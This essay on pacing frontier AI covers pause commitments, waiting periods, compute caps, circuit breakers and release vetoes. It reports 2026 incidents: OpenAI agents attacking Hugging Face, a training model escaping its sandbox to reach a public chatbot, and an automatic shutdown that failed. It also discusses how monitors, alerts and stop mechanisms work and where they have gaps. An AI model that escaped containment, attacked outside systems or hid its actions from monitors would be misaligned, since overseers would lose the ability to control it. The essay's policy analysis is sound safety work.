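A promise to pause with no exceptions could do harm if the developer misjudged the danger or if circumstances changed. For example, the developer might have to withhold a model that hospitals and power companies needed to defend themselves against criminals already using a rival's model. If keeping the promise looked absurd, the developer would probably break it, and would then find it easier to break it again without a good reason.

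The gold standard shows that a promise can include an exception and remain credible. Governments promised to exchange their currency for gold at a fixed price, but people accepted that a government might suspend the promise in a major war. Britain did so in 1797, during its wars with France, and returned to the old price in 1821. In "The Gold Standard as a Rule" (1995), Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland argued that these suspensions did not destroy trust because people could see the emergency and expected the government to return to the rule afterwards.

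By that standard, a rival's release of a dangerous model is a fairly good ground for an exception, since outsiders can test the model. A suspicion that rivals are privately careless is a poor ground, because the developer that benefits from the exception also judges the evidence. The exception should also end when the emergency does. Neither OpenAI's clause nor version 3.0 sets a date for the stricter rule to return.

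A commitment can also let the developer continue if it pays a large penalty. In the worked example, suppose the developer has deposited $1.2 billion, which it will forfeit if it continues. This raises the cost of breaking the promise to $1.8 billion, so the developer pauses when pausing costs $1.6 billion. If an emergency raised the cost of pausing to $5 billion, it would forfeit the deposit and continue. An exception with no penalty would let it continue in both cases, while an absolute ban would stop it in both. The right penalty is hard to set years ahead. A company whose sales had tripled since it made the deposit might treat losing $1.2 billion as an ordinary business expense, so the penalty would have to grow with its revenue.

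## What does a fixed waiting period achieve?

Under a fixed waiting period, a developer gains nothing by finishing its safety review early, but the wait does not ensure that anyone uses the time to look for faults. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a trial of a 14-day wait before a new model may help build the next one. Amodei also proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Forecasters who modelled these waits expect them to delay dangerous capabilities by a few weeks or months.

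### Minimum waits and deadlines

A waiting period sets a minimum time between two steps, whatever the evidence shows, while a deadline sets a maximum. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) explains that lawmakers use deadlines to make slow agencies act faster. The FDA's review dates, for example, did speed up drug approvals. A waiting period instead reduces the pressure to hurry. If nobody may use a model before day 60, a team that approves it on day 10 gains no time over one that approves it on day 60.

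In the earlier example of scientists racing to publish, a team with a 5% weekly risk of being beaten did best by publishing after 11 weeks, at 67% quality. If a rule barred everyone from publishing before week 16, the team could keep working without falling behind and would reach 80% quality. A team with a 1% weekly risk would have worked for 24 weeks anyway, so the rule would not affect it.

But the hurried team might spend the five extra weeks on something else. Similarly, a developer could leave a new model untouched for 14 days and start using it on the fifteenth, having found no faults because nobody tested it. Suppose testers have about a 10% chance of finding a particular fault in one week. If they work throughout the wait, their chance of finding it is about 18% in 14 days, 58% in 60 days and 72% in 90 days.

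*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a waiting period reserved for safety testing. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and could use that version only for safety tests until the wait ended. The wait would initially be 10 days and might later rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident, such as a harmful model that a newer one could counter. The hash would prevent a developer from testing one version and deploying another, but it would not show whether the tests were any good.

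### Anthropic's four delays

Amodei's essay of 30 November described four different delays:

| What Anthropic delayed | When the delay ends |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | In January at the earliest, or later if the company is not satisfied with its safety and security |
| General release of new frontier models | When the classifiers that block misuse are good enough |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | After more testing and stronger monitoring and controls |
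| Use of each new frontier model to make future models more capable | 14 days after its training |

Only the 14-day rule is a fixed waiting period. The limits on release and internal deployment depend on conditions, so they could last a week or a year. The pretraining delay combines a six-week minimum with a condition. Press reports blurred these differences. For example, CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) linked the six weeks to the public release of the company's latest model, although the delay applied to the training of a model that did not yet exist.

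Anthropic seems to have used the pretraining delay for security work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That figure comes from the company and gives little indication of how serious the issues were. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was a real sacrifice, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and needed its chips for the later phases anyway. Outsiders would have to see the company's computing schedule to check.

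The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models, which then help to build even better ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that Anthropic's staff can still use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days. Amodei called the rule an experiment and said the company might lengthen the wait.

Amodei's proposed law would impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend, on any frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". He treats self-improvement as a spectrum, from models writing code for routine tasks such as filtering data, as they have for years, to models building their successors without any human understanding what they had done. He suggests the wait as a way to draw a line somewhere between the two.

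Häggström (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. But a company that waits alone gives up part of its lead, whereas if every company waits 60 days, their order stays roughly the same.

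### How much time would the waits buy?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has estimated how far each measure would push back two milestones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays:

| Wait before a model may help build the next | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
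|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland stresses that these medians come from wide distributions. In his estimate for the longer wait, he assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. In the 14-day estimate, he assumes that the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid self-improvement.

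Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Their results only weakly confirm the group's estimates, because both sets depend on the same model.

The delays are modest because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose AI does all the research, research speed is proportional to the ability of the model in use, and that ability doubles every six months without a wait. If researchers may use only models that are at least two months old, the model in use will be about 17% less able than the newest one, and research will be slower by the same proportion. Each doubling will then take about 7.3 months, so four doublings will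 take 29 months instead of 24. With a 14-day wait, the model in use will be only 5% less able than the newest one, and four doublings will take about five weeks longer than with no wait. The total delay can be longer than the wait itself because the wait slows the development of every generation of models.

Häggström made a simpler estimate. He supposed that six more generations of Claude would be enough for AI to escape Anthropic's control, and multiplied six by the 14-day wait to get a total delay of 84 days. He notes that this assumes all progress stops during each wait. If research continues on the older model, the total delay would be shorter.

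All of these figures fall far short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in his September essay. But they help explain why he might accept 14 days alone but not 60 or 90. A loss of two to four weeks would leave most of a three-month lead, while a loss of two to five months could use it up.

The pretraining delay would matter even less to the pace of AI. Lifland's model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two or three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks, so the training run will start later but with better methods. Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" because US developers are so close together. Both can be right, since a company can lose customers to a rival while the field barely slows down. An estimate of lost time also does not measure the delay's effect on safety.

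How well a wait works also depends on which models it covers. If a rule applied only to models at least 10% better than their predecessors, a developer could make four improvements of 9% each and end up with a model 41% better without waiting. annawang's proposed rule would prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait.

### Waits or limits on research computing?

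A government could instead limit the computing power that developers spend on making models more capable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare such caps with two restrictions on the models used for research. A lag allows only models above a certain age, and a freeze bars models above a fixed level of ability. They tentatively think caps are about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better. Ideally, they would combine a cap with a lag or freeze, because a cap slows research immediately and the other two have longer-term benefits.

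The estimated delay from a cap on capabilities research is much longer. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting this research to 15% of a company's computing from January 2027 would delay the period of rapid self-improvement by a year. In their example of a company without a cap, capabilities research takes 64% of computing. The cap would shift the excess to customers and safety research.

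A formula used by Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, suggests why the difference is so large. It makes the speed of software progress proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing^0.45,

where labour includes work done by AI. Cutting computing from 64% to 15% of the total would nearly halve the speed of progress. In the two-month example above, researchers use a model that is 17% less able. If that is equivalent to losing 17% of their labour, progress slows by only about 10%. Tadepalli also argues that AI itself explains less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80%, because a company whose researchers get more done has good reason to give them more chips. A wait does nothing about those chips.

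A fixed wait could become more useful over time relative to a cap set as a percentage. The cap allows more research whenever the company buys more chips. The wait becomes more effective as AI does more of the research and the gap between successive models grows.

Caps are also harder to define. Larsen and Dean want companies to log every computing job and have an auditor check how they classify it. They would count safety research as capabilities work if it also made models more capable, but they admit many cases are unclear. Anthropic's exemption for safety work during its 14-day wait raises the same problem. For example, a better way to detect when a model cheats on a task could also make the model better at the task.

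Waits and caps both apply without anyone having to prove that a model is dangerous. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers this an advantage over rules that hold back a model until its developer convinces auditors that it is safe. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors under commercial pressure would probably approve models they should have stopped. He compares such rules to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. For now he would prefer a six-month wait, a limit on research computing, or both.

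Amodei is open to limits on computing but prefers to block models that lack adequate safeguards, because this rewards developers for building safer ones. A fixed wait gives no such reward, since it delays every model equally, however carefully it was tested. Which approach works better depends largely on how well auditors can judge safety. A safeguard requirement delays the right models only if auditors can identify them, while a fixed wait at least guarantees some delay even if they can't. A law could require both, so that no model could go ahead before day 60 or without passing the review.

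Slowing capabilities research may add little safety if developers can get enough computing for safety work elsewhere. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that can take computing for safety from either its capabilities research or its customers. In the model, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving computing from customers to safety research early on reduces it to 51% without delaying any capability. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed research lowered the chance by less than one further percentage point. But these results depend heavily on how quickly extra computing makes AI safer, which nobody has measured reliably.

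### Waiting periods for handguns and mergers

A waiting period can change what people do even if nobody investigates anything during it. Some American states make handgun buyers wait a few days before they can collect the weapon. "Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths" (Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin, 2017) estimates, using every change in these state laws since 1970, that the waits reduced gun homicides by about 17%. Evidence from a federal law that temporarily imposed a wait on some states in 1994 also supports this result. The waits probably work because some buyers act in anger, which passes before they receive the gun.

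A developer's reasons for using a new model rarely disappear in two weeks, because it has planned the model for months and its rivals will still be there when the wait ends. Unlike a developer, a gun buyer is not usually racing anyone. The comparison with gun purchases fits better when the pressure is brief, as in the earlier example of a nervous developer that released its model because of a rumour. A 14-day wait might have given it time to learn that the rumour was false.

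American merger rules combine a fixed wait with an investigation. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify two federal agencies and usually wait 30 days before completing it. If officials ask for more information, the wait generally lasts until 30 days after both companies have supplied it, which gives them good reason to respond quickly. Officials make such requests in only a few per cent of cases, so most mergers go ahead after the basic wait or sooner.

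Congress wanted regulators to review mergers before they closed because merged companies are hard to separate. The government took about 17 years to undo a 1957 merger between two gas pipeline companies, El Paso and Pacific Northwest. A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, so the case for reviewing that decision beforehand is even stronger.

Anthropic's 14-day wait lacks the most useful part of merger review, because no outsider can extend it by asking for more evidence. Waiting could also hurt an AI developer more than it hurts merging companies, since the developer may lose its lead, while merging companies are normally bound by a contract as they wait. The 30-day merger wait is also a deadline for officials, who must decide by then whether to ask for more evidence and may rush, as the FDA's reviewers did. Companies sometimes withdraw their notice and file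 it again to give officials another 30 days.

### Releasing to a few customers first

A developer can lose less by waiting if it gives a few trusted customers access before everyone else. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) compares the model's hacking ability to that of a nation state. Anthropic put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale about two months later.

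In the invented meeting described earlier, a two-week delay cost the developer $40 million in sales, and a serious fault would have done $2 billion of damage. The delay was worthwhile if the tests had more than a 2% chance of finding such a fault. If trusted customers paid $15 million during those two weeks, the delay would cost only $25 million, and the chance would only need to be above 1.25%. The customers might also find faults that the developer's testers missed.

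Early access helps defenders only if they have enough people to repair the flaws they find. Trusted customers are also a poor sample of future users, because a bank looking for flaws in its own software is unlikely to try the tricks a criminal would use to get past the model's safeguards. The choice of customers can be unfair too, since a small hospital may need protection as much as a large bank but lack the staff to join the programme.

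A restricted release also does not slow the development of the next model, because the developer can use the new model in its own research from the first day, while outsiders wait for access. Anthropic's 14-day rule applies to that internal use but lets the company sell the model immediately. A developer that wanted to delay both internal use and sales would need a restricted release as well as a rule like Anthropic's.

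## How should a circuit breaker for AI be built?

A circuit breaker for AI should stop a single suspicious run automatically and immediately. People should decide on wider halts and follow restart conditions written in advance. Unlike a fixed waiting period, which delays every model, a circuit breaker causes little delay until something trips it. But its designers have to decide what counts as a sign of danger, and they will sometimes get it wrong. Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers for decades, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 provide some early evidence from AI.

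### Circuit breakers in stock markets

In October 1987, American share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day. A presidential commission led by Nicholas Brady investigated the crash. According to Bloomberg's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?* (2020), the commission's 1988 report was the first to recommend circuit breakers. A trading halt would give traders time to find out what was happening and look for buyers.

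Today's American rules compare the S&P 500, an index of large companies, with its closing value on the previous day. *Stock market circuit breakers*, a guide on the US government's website for investors, lists three thresholds:

| Fall in the index | Halt |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15 minutes, if it happens before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | 15 minutes, if it happens before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | The rest of the day |

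The halt applies to every American exchange, so nobody can simply move their selling to another one.

Regulators at first set the trigger for halting stock trading too high. The old thresholds were falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow Jones index, according to the SEC, the US market regulator. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, prices plunged and recovered within minutes without reaching the 10% threshold. *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers* (2020), from the American exchange IEX, describes a consensus that a halt would have been better. The present thresholds replaced the old ones in 2013.

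Market-wide circuit breakers had their first real test in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A 7% fall in the index halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, but the index never reached the 13% threshold. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more just after trading resumed, but that the halts encouraged people to buy the worst-hit shares and helped to stabilise the market overall. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and their industry advisers, concluded that the halts had worked as intended. However, exchanges have an interest in judging their own rules favourably, and four halts in one crisis are a small sample.

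### Rushing to act before the halt

China's experience was much worse. At the start of 2016, its regulators introduced a breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the main share index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The index passed both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, when the market closed after less than half an hour of trading. On both days, the index reached the second threshold within minutes of trading resuming. The regulators suspended the breaker after four trading days.

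Many observers blamed the magnet effect, in which traders rush to act before a halt and so help to cause it. Someone who needs to sell today and sees the index down 4.5% knows that a fall of another half a point could stop them from selling, so they sell at once, which pushes the index closer to the threshold. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam (1994) showed in a mathematical model that a breaker can lead traders to trade earlier, which can make prices swing more and a halt more likely. "The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers" (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, reaches a similar result. In its model, investors who have borrowed to buy shares have to sell some to reduce their debts before a halt stops them from selling, and more pessimistic investors will buy those shares only at a lower price.

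This effect does not always occur. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade association, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the American halts of March 2020. The Chinese rules gave people a stronger reason to rush. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would lock sellers out for the rest of the day, whereas in the United States a further fall of six points would bring another 15-minute halt. Chinese traders also had other reasons to sell, including the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders, so the breaker may not have caused all of the selling.

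An AI developer could respond to an expected halt in the same way. Suppose a team needs three weeks for an experiment with a new model. In four weeks, the company will test the model for dangerous hacking ability, and the team thinks there is a 40% chance that the result will halt all work on the model for 60 days. If the team starts now, it will finish before the test. If it first spends two weeks checking that the experiment is properly isolated, it will still have a week of work left at the time of the test. Doing the check would therefore delay the experiment by an expected 24 days in addition to the two weeks, so the breaker gives the team a reason to skip a safety check.

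The company could remove this extra disadvantage by letting properly checked work continue during a halt, or by not announcing test dates. It could also require the check before any experiment. A rushed release would be harder to repair, because a developer that expected a government to halt its work could publish the model's weights first, and no later order could recall them. People might also avoid the trigger by putting off a test they expect the model to fail, so the team that wants to proceed should not set the test dates. The incentive to rush in these ways is real, though there is no public evidence yet of an AI developer doing so.

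### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI discovered on 20 July 2026 that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, and moved to shut them down. According to its 18 August account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped its frontier models from running code or using tools with internet access in its research clusters. It reviewed each kind of work separately before letting that work resume.

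A second trigger came on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks without human help (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). OpenAI halted any Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

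In the August account, OpenAI also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates its start to late July, so OpenAI announced the pause after most or all of it had passed, although some reports treated it as a plan. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

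Only part of this response was a circuit breaker in the strict sense. OpenAI had written the "Critical" threshold into its framework before Astra existed, and the framework specified what the company should do when a model might have reached that threshold. In contrast, managers decided on the two-week pause after an incident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that such pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

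In the July incident, too, the breaker should have tripped much earlier. Forlini reports that OpenAI staff later said the agents had been working together for months before the attack. The company had focused its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* quotes the company as admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

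OpenAI then extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. It aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. In OpenAI's account, people had to carry out the pause, although press reports described it as automatic.

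OpenAI does not seem to have lost its place in the race by pausing. On 3 September, 16 days after the August account, it began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). The first release was limited to selected cybersecurity and business customers (Gulf News, 2026, *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*). Paying ChatGPT users were due to get the model over the following week (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*). The quick release may mean that the new safeguards were ready or that OpenAI was in a hurry, and outsiders had little evidence to tell which.

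Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not publicly treat the pause as an example to follow. It argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, Anthropic revealed its own training pause.

### The September incident

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training reached a public chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The new monitoring worked, but the stop did not. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives this sequence:

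| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Monitoring system raises an alert | Within 15 minutes of the incident |
| A human acknowledges the alert | 3 minutes later |
| Automatic shutdown | Failed |
| A human stops the run | About 2.5 hours later |

吴 (2026), in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, reports the same intervals from OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones, but it is still an important failure. Detection and human attention, which are usually hard to make fast, took at most 18 minutes, yet the run then continued for more than eight times as long.

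OpenAI announced a second, wider pause on 25 September. It differed from the summer pause in several ways:

| | Summer pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, and some work with tools | Training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models |
| What continued | Smaller training runs, other research and customer products | ChatGPT and the public API, through which other companies use the models |
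| Length | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run | Until 1 October |
| Condition for restarting | Each kind of work had to meet new security requirements | Proof that the gap was closed, and more simulated attacks |
| Next flagship release | GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September | GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November |

千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that customer services continued. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during the second pause, but it did so because of the model's safety test results.

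The restart became public on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training* (2026) reports that OpenAI had set teams of AI agents to attack its restricted environments and had fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that internal use also resumed and that OpenAI now bars internet access during frontier training. OpenAI has since made the stop faster, and it now takes at most 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞.

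### What should trip the breaker?

A stock exchange can base its trigger on a public index that nobody can dispute. An AI developer has no such index, so it needs several triggers, including dangerous test results, attempts to get past controls and gaps in the monitoring itself. Incidents are the easiest triggers to agree on, but the harm may already have happened by then. Signs of a dangerous ability come earlier but are easier to dispute. Two of OpenAI's rules handled this sensibly by treating doubt as enough reason to act. OpenAI restricted Astra because it could not rule out the danger, and it told staff to pause unless they could show that an alert was false.

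Deciding how sensitive to make the trigger is harder. Suppose a developer carries out 10,010 runs a year, 10 of them dangerous. Missing a dangerous run costs $20 million on average, and a needless halt costs $500,000 because it stops a whole group of runs for a day.

| Setting | Dangerous runs caught | Harmless runs halted | Missed dangers a year | Needless halts a year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
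| Sensitive | 99% | 2% | 0.1 | 200 | $102 million |
| Middle | 90% | 0.2% | 1 | 20 | $30 million |
| Insensitive | 60% | 0.01% | 4 | 1 | $80.5 million |

The middle setting leads to the smallest losses here. At the sensitive setting, about 95% of halts are needless because real dangers are rare, which is also why most nuclear alarms were false.

The sensitive setting may also be less safe than it looks. Staff would face about four halts a week, nearly all of them false alarms. Some would start to clear alerts without looking, and a manager with a deadline might ask an engineer to switch the breaker off until the end of the month. China's regulators abandoned their breaker in its first week, and Strategic Air Command defeated a safeguard its officers disliked by setting the codes to strings of zeros. If staff cancelled more than about one halt in eleven without checking, the sensitive setting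 would stop fewer dangerous runs than the middle setting. If they cancelled three in ten, it would stop only 69%, compared with the middle setting's 90%.

The result changes if the breaker stops only one run for an hour, at a cost of $50,000. The sensitive setting then costs $12 million a year and the middle one $21 million. A developer should therefore use a sensitive trigger for a brief, narrow halt and require stronger evidence for a long, wide one. The American market thresholds work the same way, as did NORAD's three levels of conference.

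A developer also needs to review the circuit breaker's settings after both near misses and false trips, as American regulators did after 2010. The review should take place outside a crisis and leave a written record. Otherwise, a company under pressure could call any weakening of the trigger a recalibration.

### Should it act automatically?

The narrow halt should be automatic because AI agents act much faster than people. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds could have taken about 1,000 actions in September's 168 minutes. It could take 360 under OpenAI's August rule, which allows up to 30 minutes for the alert and another 30 for the staff to respond, but only three if it were stopped within 35 seconds.

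Automation is far less dangerous in an AI circuit breaker than it was in the Soviet Perimeter system, because a mistaken halt wastes time and computing power, while a mistaken nuclear launch would kill millions of people. Nolan describes an automatic system that Anthropic uses to scan a model's actions, end the task if the model appears to be trying to escape or exploit its test environment, and alert a human.

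But the September failure shows the risk of relying on a stop command that has to arrive and work. A more robust design would give every run a permission that expires after, say, five minutes unless it is renewed, and an alert would block renewal. If the stop command failed, the run would still end within five minutes. Faults in the renewal system would mostly cause needless halts, which are easier to notice than a broken stop mechanism.

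Developers should also test the stop itself. If software changes have a 2% chance of breaking it each week and nobody checks it, it has about an 82% chance of still working after ten weeks. A weekly drill with immediate repairs would keep that chance at about 98%. OpenAI's simulated attacks after September tested whether agents could get out, which is a separate question from whether the company could stop them once they had.

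People should still decide on the wider halts, because a pause in all frontier training is expensive and a system that monitors one run may not be able to detect the same fault in others. The staff on duty need the authority to order the pause without waiting for an executive, and assurance that the company will not punish them for a false alarm.

### What should it halt?

The halt should cover everything that shares the failed part. In September, OpenAI traced the problem to its network restrictions, which also protected other runs, so stopping one run would not have been enough. If the problem had been a badly designed task in a single experiment, stopping all frontier training would have been excessive.

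OpenAI's pause was much easier to accept because keeping ChatGPT available protected most of the company's revenue. Customer services can reasonably continue if the fault lies in the research environment, but the halt should include them if the danger comes from the model's own tendencies and customers use the same model. This distinction mattered in July because customers already had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) distinguishes it from the other model, which was unreleased. The case for keeping GPT-5.6 Sol on sale was that OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards for those tests, as Constantin notes.

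Some work should continue during a halt because it helps to end it. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new environments before other research. Such an exemption needs limits, as does the one for safety work in Anthropic's 14-day wait. A simple rule would be to allow only work that investigates the incident or tests the repair, and to log every run.

A market-wide halt also prevents anyone from gaining ground while it lasts, which no single company can do by pausing on its own. Altman wrote in August that the field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". Shared triggers would reduce how much ground a company loses by stopping, though they require some agreement among rivals.

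### How long should it last, and what must happen before restart?

A fifteen-minute trading halt can be enough in a stock market because traders mostly need time to get information. An AI developer usually has to repair something and can't know in advance how long the repair will take. If the halt ends on a fixed date, the developer may restart with the fault still there, but if it ends only when managers feel ready, they will face daily pressure to restart.

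Combining a minimum period with a condition for resuming deals with both problems. For example, a wide halt could last at least seven days, so that hurrying would gain nothing, and then continue until the repair passes its tests. In September, OpenAI stated a condition but no minimum. It told reporters that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). Training resumed six days after the announcement. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether that was too soon, because they cannot measure OpenAI's confidence.

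The team that wants to restart should have to explain what caused the incident, show that the repair withstands deliberate attacks, check whether other runs have the same weakness, and demonstrate in a drill that the stop works. Someone who is not responsible for the project's schedule should then check this evidence before the restart. In OpenAI's case, outside checking was incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

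The model may need correcting as well as its environment. OpenAI decided not to resume the run involved in the September incident and planned a new one with more alignment training. According to 千龙网, the training had already penalised such escapes. Resuming the old run could therefore have preserved a habit that the penalty had failed to remove.

Even a careful review will miss problems. If an environment has five weaknesses and simulated attacks have an 80% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all five is about one in three. OpenAI had strengthened its environments before the September incident, and NORAD's first software repair in June 1980 failed within days. A developer should restart in stages, with small runs under close monitoring before large ones. If the breaker trips again for a related reason, the next halt should have a longer minimum length and a stricter outside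 check.

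## Who should be able to stop a release?

Only governments and people inside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can stop those companies' releases. Within the companies, executives who are also responsible for revenue usually make the final decision. Outside evaluators can publish criticism but cannot block a release. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 suggests that a veto does little good if its holder must first prove the danger.

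### Two keys and one president

To launch an American silo missile, two officers must turn their keys at almost the same moment, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both. Yet the president can order a launch alone, without the defense secretary's agreement. The war room checks a code to confirm who is giving the order, but does not judge whether the order is wise.

The political scientist Peter Feaver described the "always/never" dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Leaders want nuclear weapons to always work when properly ordered and never go off otherwise. Each extra lock or required signature makes accidental or unauthorized use less likely, but it also adds a way for a valid order to fail.

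Minuteman missiles show how much good design can ease this. Five crews share control of a squadron, and commands from any two are enough to launch. Suppose each crew has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to launch without orders and a 10% chance of being unable to carry out a valid one. If a single crew could launch, the chance of an unauthorised launch would be about 1 in 200. Requiring two crews lowers that to about 1 in 100,000, and a valid order would still succeed 99.95% of the time. If all five had to act, a valid order would succeed only 59% of the time.

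Under the same design, three crews who thought the president had gone mad could not prevent the launch. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

Planners accepted the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike mainly because a second approval might take minutes the president did not have. A president deciding whether to use nuclear weapons before an enemy does usually has more time. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed in "The President and the Bomb" (2018) that the defense secretary and the attorney general should have to certify such a first-use order.

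An AI developer can give several people the power to refuse a release, because releasing a model a week late loses only some sales. But an order to stop must always work, and OpenAI's did not in September 2026.

### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the joints between booster segments would move too slowly in the cold to hold back the burning gas. Forecasters expected the temperature to fall well below freezing overnight. On the coldest previous launch, at 53°F (12°C), hot gas had got past a seal. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch below that temperature.

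The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for President Reagan, reconstructed the teleconference that followed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, disputed the data and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections. Jerald Mason, a senior manager, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided among themselves to recommend the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

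If Hardy meant what he said, Thiokol had a veto that night, and NASA did not override it. Thiokol's managers gave it up because they could not meet the standard of proof they felt NASA was asking for. Boisjoly testified that the engineers had to prove the launch unsafe, the reverse of normal practice. Lund told the Commission that Thiokol could not prove absolutely that the motor would fail. The senior NASA officials who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching.

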